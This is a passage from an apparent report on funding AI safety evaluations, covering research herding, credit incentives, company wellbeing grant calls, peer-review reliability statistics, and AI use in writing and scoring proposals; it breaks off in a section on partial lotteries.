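In the model, researchers choose projects in two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first round before the second. Any number of researchers can choose the same project, and each receives the project's full value. In one example, five researchers choose among five projects, each with a 20% chance of being worth 15, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. With no further information, the researchers each try a different project in the first round, then all choose the best one in the second. Each earns 14.6 on average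 over the two rounds, and the group finds a project worth 15 about two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average, so a researcher who tries one expects to lose 2.4 in the first round. The 20% chance of earning 9 more in the second round is worth only 1.8. All five therefore choose the known project twice and earn 12 each, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Exploring would have helped the whole group, but the researcher who explores expects to earn less.

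The team tested this on 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden behind five virtual mountains. When the team revealed a gem of middling value, the share of other mountains that a group explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. The chance of finding the most valuable gem fell by 56%, and earnings fell by about 5%.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than if early work had produced only weak leads. The average delay was 2.8 years. For example, researchers studying Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, found a moderate link to a gene called *APOA1* in 1982 and concentrated on it. Nobody identified the real cause, *ABCA1*, until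 1999.

A published benchmark can have the same effect as *APOA1*. Once one team has published a respectable test of hacking, the next team knows that such a test is feasible and that reviewers will take it seriously. A team that chooses an untested threat may spend a year discovering that it can't build a valid test. If it finds a workable method, other teams can copy it.

Competition weakens the effect. In the experiment, the effect shrank when only three players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could. Applicants compete for a limited budget, which ought to push them toward different threats. But the players could see which mountains others had already picked, and applicants to an open call usually can't see one another's proposals. The grantmaker's post gave applicants a little of that information, but they had only a week to use it.

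### Credit, publication and jobs

Philosophers of science have worked out how researchers who care about credit would divide themselves among methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers a community with two methods for solving a problem, one more promising than the other. If everyone independently picks the better method, each additional researcher adds less, and nobody tries the alternative.

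Kitcher's algebra also works for two threats. Suppose ten teams can build tests of cyberattacks or of agents misleading their supervisors. If *n* teams work on a threat, the chance that at least one produces an adequate test is

*p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kn*</sup>),

where *p* is the highest chance that any amount of effort could achieve and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. Let *p* be 0.9 for cyberattacks and 0.6 for misleading supervisors, which is harder to test, and let *k* be 0.5 for both.

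| Teams on cyberattacks | Teams on misleading supervisors | Expected number of threats with an adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.38 |

When all ten teams work on cyberattacks, the tenth raises the chance of an adequate test by only 0.4 percentage points. By moving to the other threat, that team would create a 24% chance of a test where there had been none. With *N* teams in all, the best number to put on cyberattacks is

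*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*,

which gives 5.4 here, or five in whole teams.

Teams that ask only which threat is easier to test will all choose cyberattacks. Kitcher found that selfish teams may do better. Suppose the teams working on a threat are equally likely to get the credit for a successful test. Each will leave a crowded threat when its chance of credit is higher elsewhere. In this example they settle at six and four, which is almost as good as the best division.

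Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science's usual reward system helps allocate effort among research projects. Under the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens shows that the rule works especially well when making the same discovery again adds little benefit.

AI evaluation teams may have less reason to avoid crowded threats than this implies, because a team that comes second can still earn much of the credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects in science receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. A second hacking benchmark can also claim to be harder or more realistic than the first, and may replace it once models score near the maximum on the older one. Kitcher's selfish researchers also need at least a rough idea of how many others are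 working on each option, which applicants to an open call may lack.

Kitcher also considers problems on which a few people make little progress until enough others join them. In a large community, nobody gains by being the first to leave the popular option, so everyone can get stuck there. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. Similarly, a threat whose evaluation needs new simulated environments or access to clinicians may attract nobody until several people can start together.

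Career incentives can make an unusual choice even riskier. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that working on little-studied genes could increase the career risk for junior scientists. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues describe a machine-learning culture that undervalued building datasets compared with inventing algorithms, and in which researchers used well-known benchmarks to give their work legitimacy. They studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine-learning tasks and measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the rise was smaller in language processing. By 2020, the median for a task was 0.60.

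This history is about which datasets people use. Many more people now build tests, as Wang's count shows, but *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found that a few organisations still dominate language-model benchmarks, while the many others have little influence. Some concentration is useful because shared tests make models easier to compare.

AI companies also help decide which tests become well known. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembled published scores on 133 benchmarks and found that about four in five came from the model provider's own materials. Most of the scores were for mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and general knowledge. Researchers who want companies to report their new benchmark, perhaps because they hope to work at one, have a reason to build it in those areas. This is an inference from the subjects the scores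 cover, since the study did not examine why researchers chose their subjects.

### Three company calls on users' wellbeing

Between December 2025 and September 2026, two AI companies offered up to $12 million in three funding calls on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. That is more than the AI Safety Fund holds for all the subjects it covers.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for research on the risks and benefits of AI for mental health, including datasets and evaluations. The call was open from 1 to 19 December and drew more than 1,000 entries, or about one for every $2,000 on offer. Some entrants may have had projects ready, but the response suggests that a call can quickly attract a lot of work to a subject.

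Anthropic followed in August 2026 with $5 million for open-source evaluations of wellbeing. The company said that one answer is often not enough to tell whether a model is behaving well. For example, diet and exercise advice may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder earlier in the conversation. Anthropic wanted clinicians to help design tests that penalise both harmful answers and needless refusals.

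On 8 September, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announced another $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17. The call was mostly for studies of AI's effects on teenagers, but it included research evaluating safeguards.

The run of calls could be a fashion, a reasonable response to new evidence of harm, or a product of the companies' own interests. These explanations lead to different predictions about where money goes:

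| Explanation | What the money should follow | A case that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Press coverage and other funders' calls | A much-discussed harm attracts money without new evidence |
| Evidence of harm | Findings on how many people suffer and how badly | A well-documented harm attracts money without much press coverage |
| Company interest | Lawsuits, regulation and sales that affect the funder | Companies pay for tests of harms that threaten their business but neglect equally well-documented harms that don't |

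To run the test, someone would record these factors for a range of harms every few months, along with the money offered by AI companies and by funders with no AI product to sell. The useful cases are those where the explanations make different predictions. The example of chatbots mishandling a teenager in distress is little help on its own in choosing between them, because the harm is serious, widely discussed and dangerous for the company at the same time.

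Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* made a similar comparison for human genes that new genome-wide experiments had linked to the disease. Papers on COVID-19 had so far ignored these genes unless scientists had studied them heavily before the pandemic. So even in an emergency, researchers followed habit more than new evidence, although it was too early to know how important each gene was or whether follow-up studies were on the way.

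The only evidence so far on the wellbeing calls is what the companies wrote. In their announcements, neither company gave figures for how many users had come to harm. OpenAI made relevance to "current public discourse on AI" a criterion in its call on teenagers, which looks like funding projects because they are topical. It also judged whether proposals complemented its internal research agenda and said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT. Both favour the company's interests, though a study of teenagers and AI could hardly leave out such a widely used product.

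The companies differ in how much control they keep over the results. Anthropic promised that grantees would work fully independently and publish their evaluations for any developer to use. OpenAI required an early update and a final report. It strongly encouraged publication but did not require it, so unfavourable findings could reach the company without being published. However, one of its criteria was whether a project would produce trustworthy findings even if they reflected badly on AI companies.

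This kind of independence doesn't protect the choice of research question. A grantee may be free to publish damaging results about wellbeing and still have no money to study a topic the company would rather not discuss. *The field factor*, a study of industry's role in science, hypothesizes more broadly that greater industry influence steers research in specific directions and makes it less likely to combine distant ideas.

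Fashion and company interest probably both shaped the OpenAI call on teenagers. Anthropic gave a more convincing reason for funding evaluations when it said that wellbeing is particularly hard to evaluate and that the industry still lacks clear standards for how models should behave in such conversations. Even if fashion and company interest played a part, $12 million wasn't necessarily too much. Open Philanthropy had required its benchmarks to address global catastrophic risks, which leaves out most harm to individual users, and it is reasonable for a company to pay to find out whether its product is hurting people. The companies can also see conversations that outsiders can't, so they may have evidence they haven't published. They could make their case much stronger by disclosing how often the problems occur.

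### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Even when somebody proposes an unusual project, reviewers may mark it down. The best evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment at an American medical school. The school asked for short research proposals on endocrine disease and received 150. The team randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 senior and junior researchers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

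To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical terms. The team then calculated the fraction of possible pairs of these terms that had never appeared together in the published literature, and ranked the proposals by that fraction. The predicted score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel (standard error 0.64). That difference is about one standard deviation of the scores, easily enough to move a proposal across the funding line in a competitive round.

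That estimate uses only 689 scores, for proposals from inside the university, because the team needed applicants' records to adjust for differences in quality. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel, a little more novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established way of thinking. But because they could randomly assign only the reviewers, not the novelty of the proposals, they can't rule out that highly novel projects really are worse on average.

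Reviewers were also harsher about subjects they knew well, giving scores roughly one point lower when their own work was very close to the proposal than when it was very distant. This result is more secure because the random assignment makes it causal.

The two findings could have opposite effects on proposals for AI evaluations. If most available reviewers work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, they may be especially alert to flaws in another test of those threats. A proposal on a neglected threat would escape some of that criticism but might lose marks for seeming too novel. A proposal that applies familiar methods to a neglected threat is probably safer than one that also invents a new kind of test.

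The format of review may also matter. The medical reviewers read about six pages and could not ask questions. Open Philanthropy's grant investigators could clear up misunderstandings with applicants, but only after an odd idea had passed the short expression-of-interest stage.

### When crowding is justified

Funders shouldn't aim for an equal number of tests per threat. In the example with ten teams, if cyberattacks matter ten times as much as agents misleading their supervisors, the best division is eight teams on cyberattacks and two on misleading agents. If effort produces results quickly, funders should abandon the lesser threat only when the difference in importance is extreme. Cyberattacks would have to matter about 60 times as much before all ten teams should work on them.

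The answer changes if good tests are very hard to build. With *k* at 0.1, a single team gets only about a tenth of the way to the highest achievable chance of success, and even the tenth team on a threat adds a useful amount. All ten teams could then belong on cyberattacks even if cyberattacks mattered less than twice as much as other threats. People who disagree about crowding may therefore be disagreeing about how quickly extra teams stop being useful. Funders could check their past grants for evidence on this, by seeing whether the fourth or fifth test of a threat found anything the earlier ones had missed.

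Replication is another good reason to fund several teams. The priority rule rewards scientists for publishing first, whether or not anyone can repeat the result, and offers little to those who check it. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that the case for this rule assumes the first finding is correct, so that a second team has nothing to contribute. Romero cites an attempt to repeat published psychology experiments in which only about 39% of the findings held up. The biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce just 11% of 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research.

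AI evaluations need such checks too, as the conflicting results from two tests of prompt injection show. But several teams working on one threat don't necessarily provide them. If each team writes new tasks, uses a different agent and chooses its own scoring rule, nobody will know why the results differ. A funder that wants replication should ask at least one team to repeat an existing test closely, and not mark its proposal down as unoriginal.

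Not every researcher has to seek out neglected threats. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) modelled communities of "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, and followers, who build on earlier work. The mavericks led the followers to produce more, and a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research. A few teams willing to build the first tests of neglected threats might be enough to draw in others.

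Work on popular subjects can also be rushed. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models competition between scientists and predicts that the most promising projects attract the most entrants, who hurry to publish before their rivals and produce the lowest-quality work. If evaluation teams behave the same way, careful replication may be most useful for the threats that already have the most tests.

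## How far reviewers agree and what their scores predict

Funders learn most of what they know about a proposal from its reviewers. If equally qualified reviewers would have chosen different projects, the funding decision depends partly on who happened to review each proposal. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong about which projects will turn out well. Researchers have studied both problems for more than 40 years, mainly at public science funders. There seems to be no published study of agreement among reviewers who choose AI safety evaluations, and the nearest evidence comes from a machine-learning conference.

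### How reliability works

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between proposals and not between reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each score is the sum of a value that belongs to the proposal and an error that belongs to one reviewer's reading of it. If the values have variance *τ*² and the errors have variance *σ*², the reliability of a single score is

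*r* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

The "value" here is the average score a proposal would get from an unlimited number of similar reviewers. This average may differ from the proposal's real merit, because reviewers can make the same mistakes.

Averaging the scores of *k* independent reviewers leaves *τ*² alone and divides *σ*² by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

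which is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is 0.2, three reviewers give 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Ten give 0.71, and it takes sixteen to reach 0.8. *R* is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate groups of *k* reviewers.

With a reliability of 0.43, scores leave much doubt about which proposals near the funding line are better. Suppose reviewers score proposals from 1 to 7 and single scores have a standard deviation of 1. Proposal A averages a third of a point more than proposal B, which can happen because one of three reviewers was one point more generous. If values and errors are normally distributed, the chance that A is really more valuable is about 62%. If A leads by a full point, the chance is still only about 81%.

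More reviewers would help, but they add a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute had over 300 applications and more than 150 external reviewers for its Systemic Safety Grants. Sixteen reviews per application would have required at least 4,800 reviews, or about 32 per reviewer. Some funders use large panels. Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance* reports that Australia's medical research council sent 2,705 proposals to 45 panels in 2009. Each panel had seven to 13 members, who all scored every proposal their panel received, but a study of the results still found that chance played a part in many decisions.

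### How far grant reviewers agree

The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is also one of the most careful. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, and the researchers fixed their questions and methods before analysing the data. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Applications averaged three to five reviewers, which raised the reliability of the mean score to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

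Most disagreement arose from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. A funder could correct for harsh and lenient reviewers, but stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and removing all harshness and leniency would have reduced average disagreement by about 1.5%. Training reviewers isn't an obvious remedy either. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

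An American experiment produced much lower figures. Forscher, Cox and colleagues, in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used scores from 412 scientists who reviewed 48 proposals for R01 grants, the main type of NIH research grant. About 26 scientists read each proposal. The average of three reviewers' scores for overall impact, the score that counts most at NIH, had a reliability of 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.8 would take 48.

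Reliability also differed by criterion. With three reviewers, the reliability of proposal rankings was highest for ratings of the investigator, at 0.35. Ranking proposals by the significance of the research with a reliability of even 0.5 would take 17 reviewers. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers can agree about investigators because they count publications and past grants. Such a count is easy to repeat but may have little to do with the project.

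The lowest figure for reviewer agreement comes from a reconstruction of NIH review with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because each panel had reached a different shared opinion. A later analysis of the experiment estimated a single reviewer's reliability at exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.14, and some people have taken this to mean that peer review is arbitrary.

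### Why zero may not mean zero

NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, at the first attempt or after revision. A narrower range of proposals reduces *τ*² in the formula for *r* but leaves *σ*², the reviewers' error, unchanged. If *τ*² is 0.34 and *σ*² is 0.66, then *r* is 0.34. If removing the weaker proposals lowers *τ*² to 0.05, *r* drops to 0.07, although the reviewers are no worse at their job.

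The same effect appears in real scores. Across a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, the reliability of one reviewer is 0.34 and that of three is 0.61. In the best-scoring two-thirds of those applications, the estimated reliability is zero. Common statistical methods can also give an estimate of exactly zero when each proposal has only two or three reviewers, even if the true figure is higher. The 48 proposals in the experiment by Forscher and colleagues all eventually won funding, though half were early versions that NIH had turned down. The figure of 0.2 is therefore probably too low for a full pool of applicants.

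This is a good reply to the claim that reviewers can't tell proposals apart. It is less reassuring for a funder with many strong applicants, whose hardest choices are among proposals in that narrow range. When the UK institute cut over 300 applications to 82, its reviewers were doing a task that reviewers do fairly well. The cut from 82 to 20 was probably much less reliable. Reviewers might do better if the funder asked them to compare the shortlisted proposals directly, since reviewers in these studies judged each proposal against the whole range of quality.

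The range of proposals can also make agreement look better or worse than it is. At Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers differed from the average score by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, less than at any of the other three funders. But Foundation Dam also had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships and networks, and suggested that the generally high quality of proposals might partly explain it. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* examined 50,727 later proposals to these schemes. All three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of one another for 25% of proposals, and no two scores were that close for 12%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much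 the proposals differed in quality.

### When reviewers ought to disagree

The argument over whether disagreement among reviewers is a fault goes back to a 1981 experiment. Cole, Cole and Simon sent 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), half of them funded, to a second set of about four reviewers each. The two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. The new ranking would have reversed NSF's decision in a quarter of cases, and the team concluded that luck in the choice of reviewers determined about half of a proposal's fate.

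Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that counting "reversals" only restates the correlations in a more alarming form. NSF staff had decided with the full set of applications in front of them, whereas the experiment used an artificial sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. The staff also read the reviewers' comments and didn't simply follow the average score. More fundamentally, he argued that some disagreement is informative and even essential in science, so it shouldn't all be treated as randomness.

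Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. They may notice technical issues on which informed people differ, although they may also receive the most difficult applications. In an AI evaluation, a security expert might admire the realism of a simulated fraud while a measurement expert sees that the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. Both could be right, and two security experts would have agreed and missed the flaw.

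Reviewers can also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. If reviewers make different mistakes, they may at least avoid rejecting the same kind of work every time. This matters for proposals about unfamiliar threats, because there is evidence that reviewers give novel proposals lower scores.

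Still, disagreement is useful only if someone uses the reasons behind it. A funder that averages an 8 and a 3 into 5.5 discards those reasons and keeps only a noisy score. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators can raise a reviewer's doubt with the applicant, so they are better placed to learn from disagreement than a funder that works down a ranked list.

### The nearest case to AI evaluations

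NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

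The two committees agreed even less about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

Funders of AI evaluations are much more selective than NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter of submissions. The average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.58. If scores follow a normal distribution, two committees with that correlation should share about 51% of their choices at the conference's acceptance rate, which is close to what happened. At the UK institute's success rate of one in 15, they would share about a third. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute's several stages of review did better or worse than this.

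Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated that half of the variation in individual scores, after correcting for harshness, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. That would put *r* at 0.5, higher than in grant review, and the correlation between committees of three at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies an *r* of about 0.29. Reviewers of the same paper may have influenced one another in discussion, which would make the shared part of their scores look larger than it was.

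Most of these results are surprisingly close when compared on the same basis. The table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to fill in figures the studies did not report, assuming four reviewers per proposal at NSF and three per paper at NeurIPS.

| Proposals or papers | Reliability of one reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
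| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 7 |
| NSF proposals, 1981 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 8 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 8–14 |
| 48 NIH proposals that all won funding eventually | 0.08 | 0.20 | 36 |

A funder of AI evaluations could reasonably assume a figure of 0.2 to 0.35 for one reviewer until it has measured its own. The figure may be lower because a conference paper reports finished work, while a proposal for an evaluation describes a test that may not be possible to build, and because specialists disagree about which threats matter. But reviewers can check some things fairly easily, such as whether the applicant has stated a threat model and whether current AI systems already solve the sample tasks.

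### Whether scores predict results

The largest study of whether reviewers' scores predict a grant's results, Li and Agha (2015), followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score ranking it among those the same committee reviewed that year, and lower scores were better. Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year and adjusted for the applicant's publications, past grants, experience and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers had therefore seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

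Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-examined the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better (lower is better), because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. In this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. If you picked one grant from the more productive half and one from the less productive half, the more productive grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out in citations, and 17% of grants with a perfect score of zero earned no citations.

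The two results are compatible. A 15% difference is about 44 citations for an average grant, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. An effect of that size shows up in an average over a hundred thousand grants but is almost useless for choosing between two. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes from the two studies that reviewers can recognise the top 2% and the weak applications, but can't rank those in between. It also notes that the top 2% may do well partly because fame attracts both good scores and citations.

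Both studies cover only funded grants because rejected projects often don't happen, and any that do have to manage without the money. Comparing them with funded projects would confuse the value of the idea with the value of the grant. But leaving out rejected applications narrows the range of quality, which weakens correlations just as it lowers reliability. A study of funded grants also can't show whether reviewers are good at stopping bad projects.

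Conference papers partly avoid this problem, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that those with better scores later received more citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of biomedical reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of that gap is due to the scale, since the "unfundable" scores covered a range about three times as wide as the fundable ones. Still, the overall evidence supports using reviewers to remove weak proposals much more than it supports trusting their ranking of the rest.

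Citations are also a poor measure of success for an AI safety evaluation, since a benchmark can become popular because it is cheap to run. More useful measures are whether the team finished the test, whether a company or government institute used it in a decision, how long it took to saturate, and whether another team could reproduce the results. Funders would learn these things within a year or two, much sooner than NIH can judge a grant. Most results from Open Philanthropy's first call, which closed in July 2024, should now be available.

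The small number of grants would limit such a study. With 20 grants, a correlation between score and outcome would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Several funders would need to pool their records and use the same definitions of success.

### Applications written with AI

Applicants increasingly use language models to write proposals. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 abstracts of funded grants for words and phrases that the models overuse. After the release of ChatGPT, these became 52% more frequent at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. The rates at NSF and UKRI have fallen since 2024–2025, perhaps only because newer models write differently or applicants have learned which words to avoid. Naser warns against treating these words as a stable sign of AI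 use. A funder that rejected proposals for containing them would mostly catch careless applicants.

The best evidence on what happens to these proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They combined confidential NSF and NIH applications from two large American universities, including unfunded ones, with public records of awards. They compared proposals by the same scientist to avoid comparing strong scientists with weak ones.

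Proposals with more signs of AI use were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. At NIH, high use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use, and with about 5% more publications but no clear increase in highly cited ones. At NSF, neither funding success nor output differed detectably with AI use.

The similarity doesn't seem to be just stylistic, because abstracts from 2021 remained about as distinctive after the team had a language model rewrite them. But the study can't show that AI caused the change, since scientists might use AI more often for safe projects than for unusual ones.

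These findings suggest two ways in which scores could become less informative. Clear writing used to be some evidence that a team had thought its project through, but a model can now supply the clarity without the thought. If proposals also become more alike, *τ*² falls, and reliability falls with it. On the other hand, scores could become more accurate where differences in writing had hidden a weak idea behind good prose or a strong one behind poor English, because models reduce those differences. The NIH result doesn't show which effect is larger, but it gives funders of AI evaluations another reason to worry about crowding, because a model trained on past awards may steer applicants toward threats that already have tests.

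AI may also increase the number of applications. *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (Think Ordo!, 2026) reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 early-career grants, about 60% more than a year earlier, leaving a success rate below 5%. The council had widened eligibility at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) attributes UKRI's high application volumes to both AI and a shortage of other funding.

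If applications rise by 60% and the number of reviews stays the same, a funder that had five reviews per proposal will have about three. With *r* at 0.25, the reliability of the average score falls from 0.63 to 0.50. The lower success rate makes the choice even more arbitrary, as it did at NeurIPS.

NIH said in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original work. Such a rule is hard to enforce, and it would be odd for a funder of AI evaluations to exclude people who are good at using AI. A better check is to ask for something that takes real work on the project, such as five sample tasks with results from a current model, or to question the applicants directly.

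### Reviews written by AI

Funders under pressure are also turning to AI to help review applications. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it was changing how it assesses grants, partly in response to generative AI. The same month, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person read them. After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Other funders could learn a lot if CRANE published how many of the eliminated proposals its human reviewers would have funded.

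*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of British applications, found an average correlation of 0.24 between the scores of two initial human reviewers. The correlation was 0.38 between two panel members, even though they scored only the proposals that had survived an earlier cut. An AI reviewer could therefore agree with a human reviewer as well as another human does and still be a poor basis for a decision.

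AI scores are cheap enough to collect by the dozen, but averaging them doesn't remove errors that a model repeats in every run, such as overrating proposals with a certain feature. The Spearman-Brown formula would give the average a reliability near 1, but only on the assumption that reviewers make independent errors. If the repeated errors vary as much between proposals as the proposals' real values do, the average of any number of runs can't have a correlation above 0.71 with those values.

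Using several models may not solve the problem. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) applied language models to the applications from Wennerås and Wold's study of Swedish medical grants, and found that the models agreed more with one another than with the human reviewers. This could happen because the models share errors, or because they are accurate and the human scores are noisy. Even a perfect measure would have a correlation of at most 0.71 with an average human score whose reliability is 0.5, so comparing AI scores with human ones can't show which are better.

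*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested AI reviewers on deliberately altered proposals and had people judge whether individual comments were valid. The systems were better at praise than at finding genuine weaknesses, and their praise matched human judgement better than their criticisms did. They also raised detailed points about compliance that human reviewers had overlooked or taken for granted. On this evidence, AI is better suited to checking whether a proposal is complete than to rejecting it. Models are improving quickly, and a funder can easily test a new one by adding flaws to old proposals.

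Using AI models to score proposals for AI evaluations raises two further problems. A proposal may contain private test tasks, which the funder should not send to a company whose models the test will measure. That company's model may also not be neutral when scoring a proposal to look for the model's faults. If a funder uses AI scores, it should keep them separate from human scores, since averaging them would hide any disagreement between the two.

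### Cheap ways to find out

A funder can begin by having reviewers score each criterion separately, such as the importance of the threat, construct validity, resistance to saturation and the team's ability to do the work. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer, separate criteria for papers so that organisers can decide which to give weight to. A separate score may be more or less reliable than an overall score, depending on the criterion. In the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, reviewers agreed more about the investigator, and less about significance, than about overall impact. Separate scores are useful mainly because they show whether two reviewers disagree about the threat or about the test, and a funder can often resolve such a disagreement with a phone call.

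The funder should be careful about adding these scores together. If reviewers agree about a team's record but not about validity, the record may determine the ranking, even if the funder gave both criteria equal weight.

Any funder whose reviewers score proposals independently can also calculate the reliability of their scores at no extra cost. It only has to save the scores reviewers gave before discussion, because discussion can lead a panel to agree on scores that another panel would not give. It should calculate reliability for all proposals and again for the shortlist, where reliability will probably be lower.

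Those scores don't show how consistent the final decisions are. A funder can measure this by sending a random tenth of its proposals through the whole process twice, with different people, as NeurIPS did. For a round of 300 proposals with three reviewers each, this would take 90 extra reviews. One round would give only a rough estimate. If 30 duplicated proposals produced a correlation of 0.5 between the two panels, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. With 100 duplicated proposals, built up over several rounds or shared between funders, it would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63.

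The funder could publish the results without revealing anything about individual applicants. A short table could give the number of proposals, the reviews per proposal, the reliability of each criterion and the share of winners that a second panel would also have chosen. Applicants would then know how much weight to give a rejection, and the funder would know how far down its ranking the order was still informative and where a lottery would work just as well.

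## How a partial lottery works and when chance is justified

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among some or all of the rest. The funder must decide which proposals enter the draw and whether they all have the same chance of winning. These choices can greatly change a proposal's chance of funding, as the four designs below show.

### Four designs applied to four proposals

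Suppose a funder can afford two of these four proposals. Three reviewers have scored each one from 0 to 1.

| Proposal | Reviews | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.80–1.00 |
| B | 0.35, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.35–0.90 |
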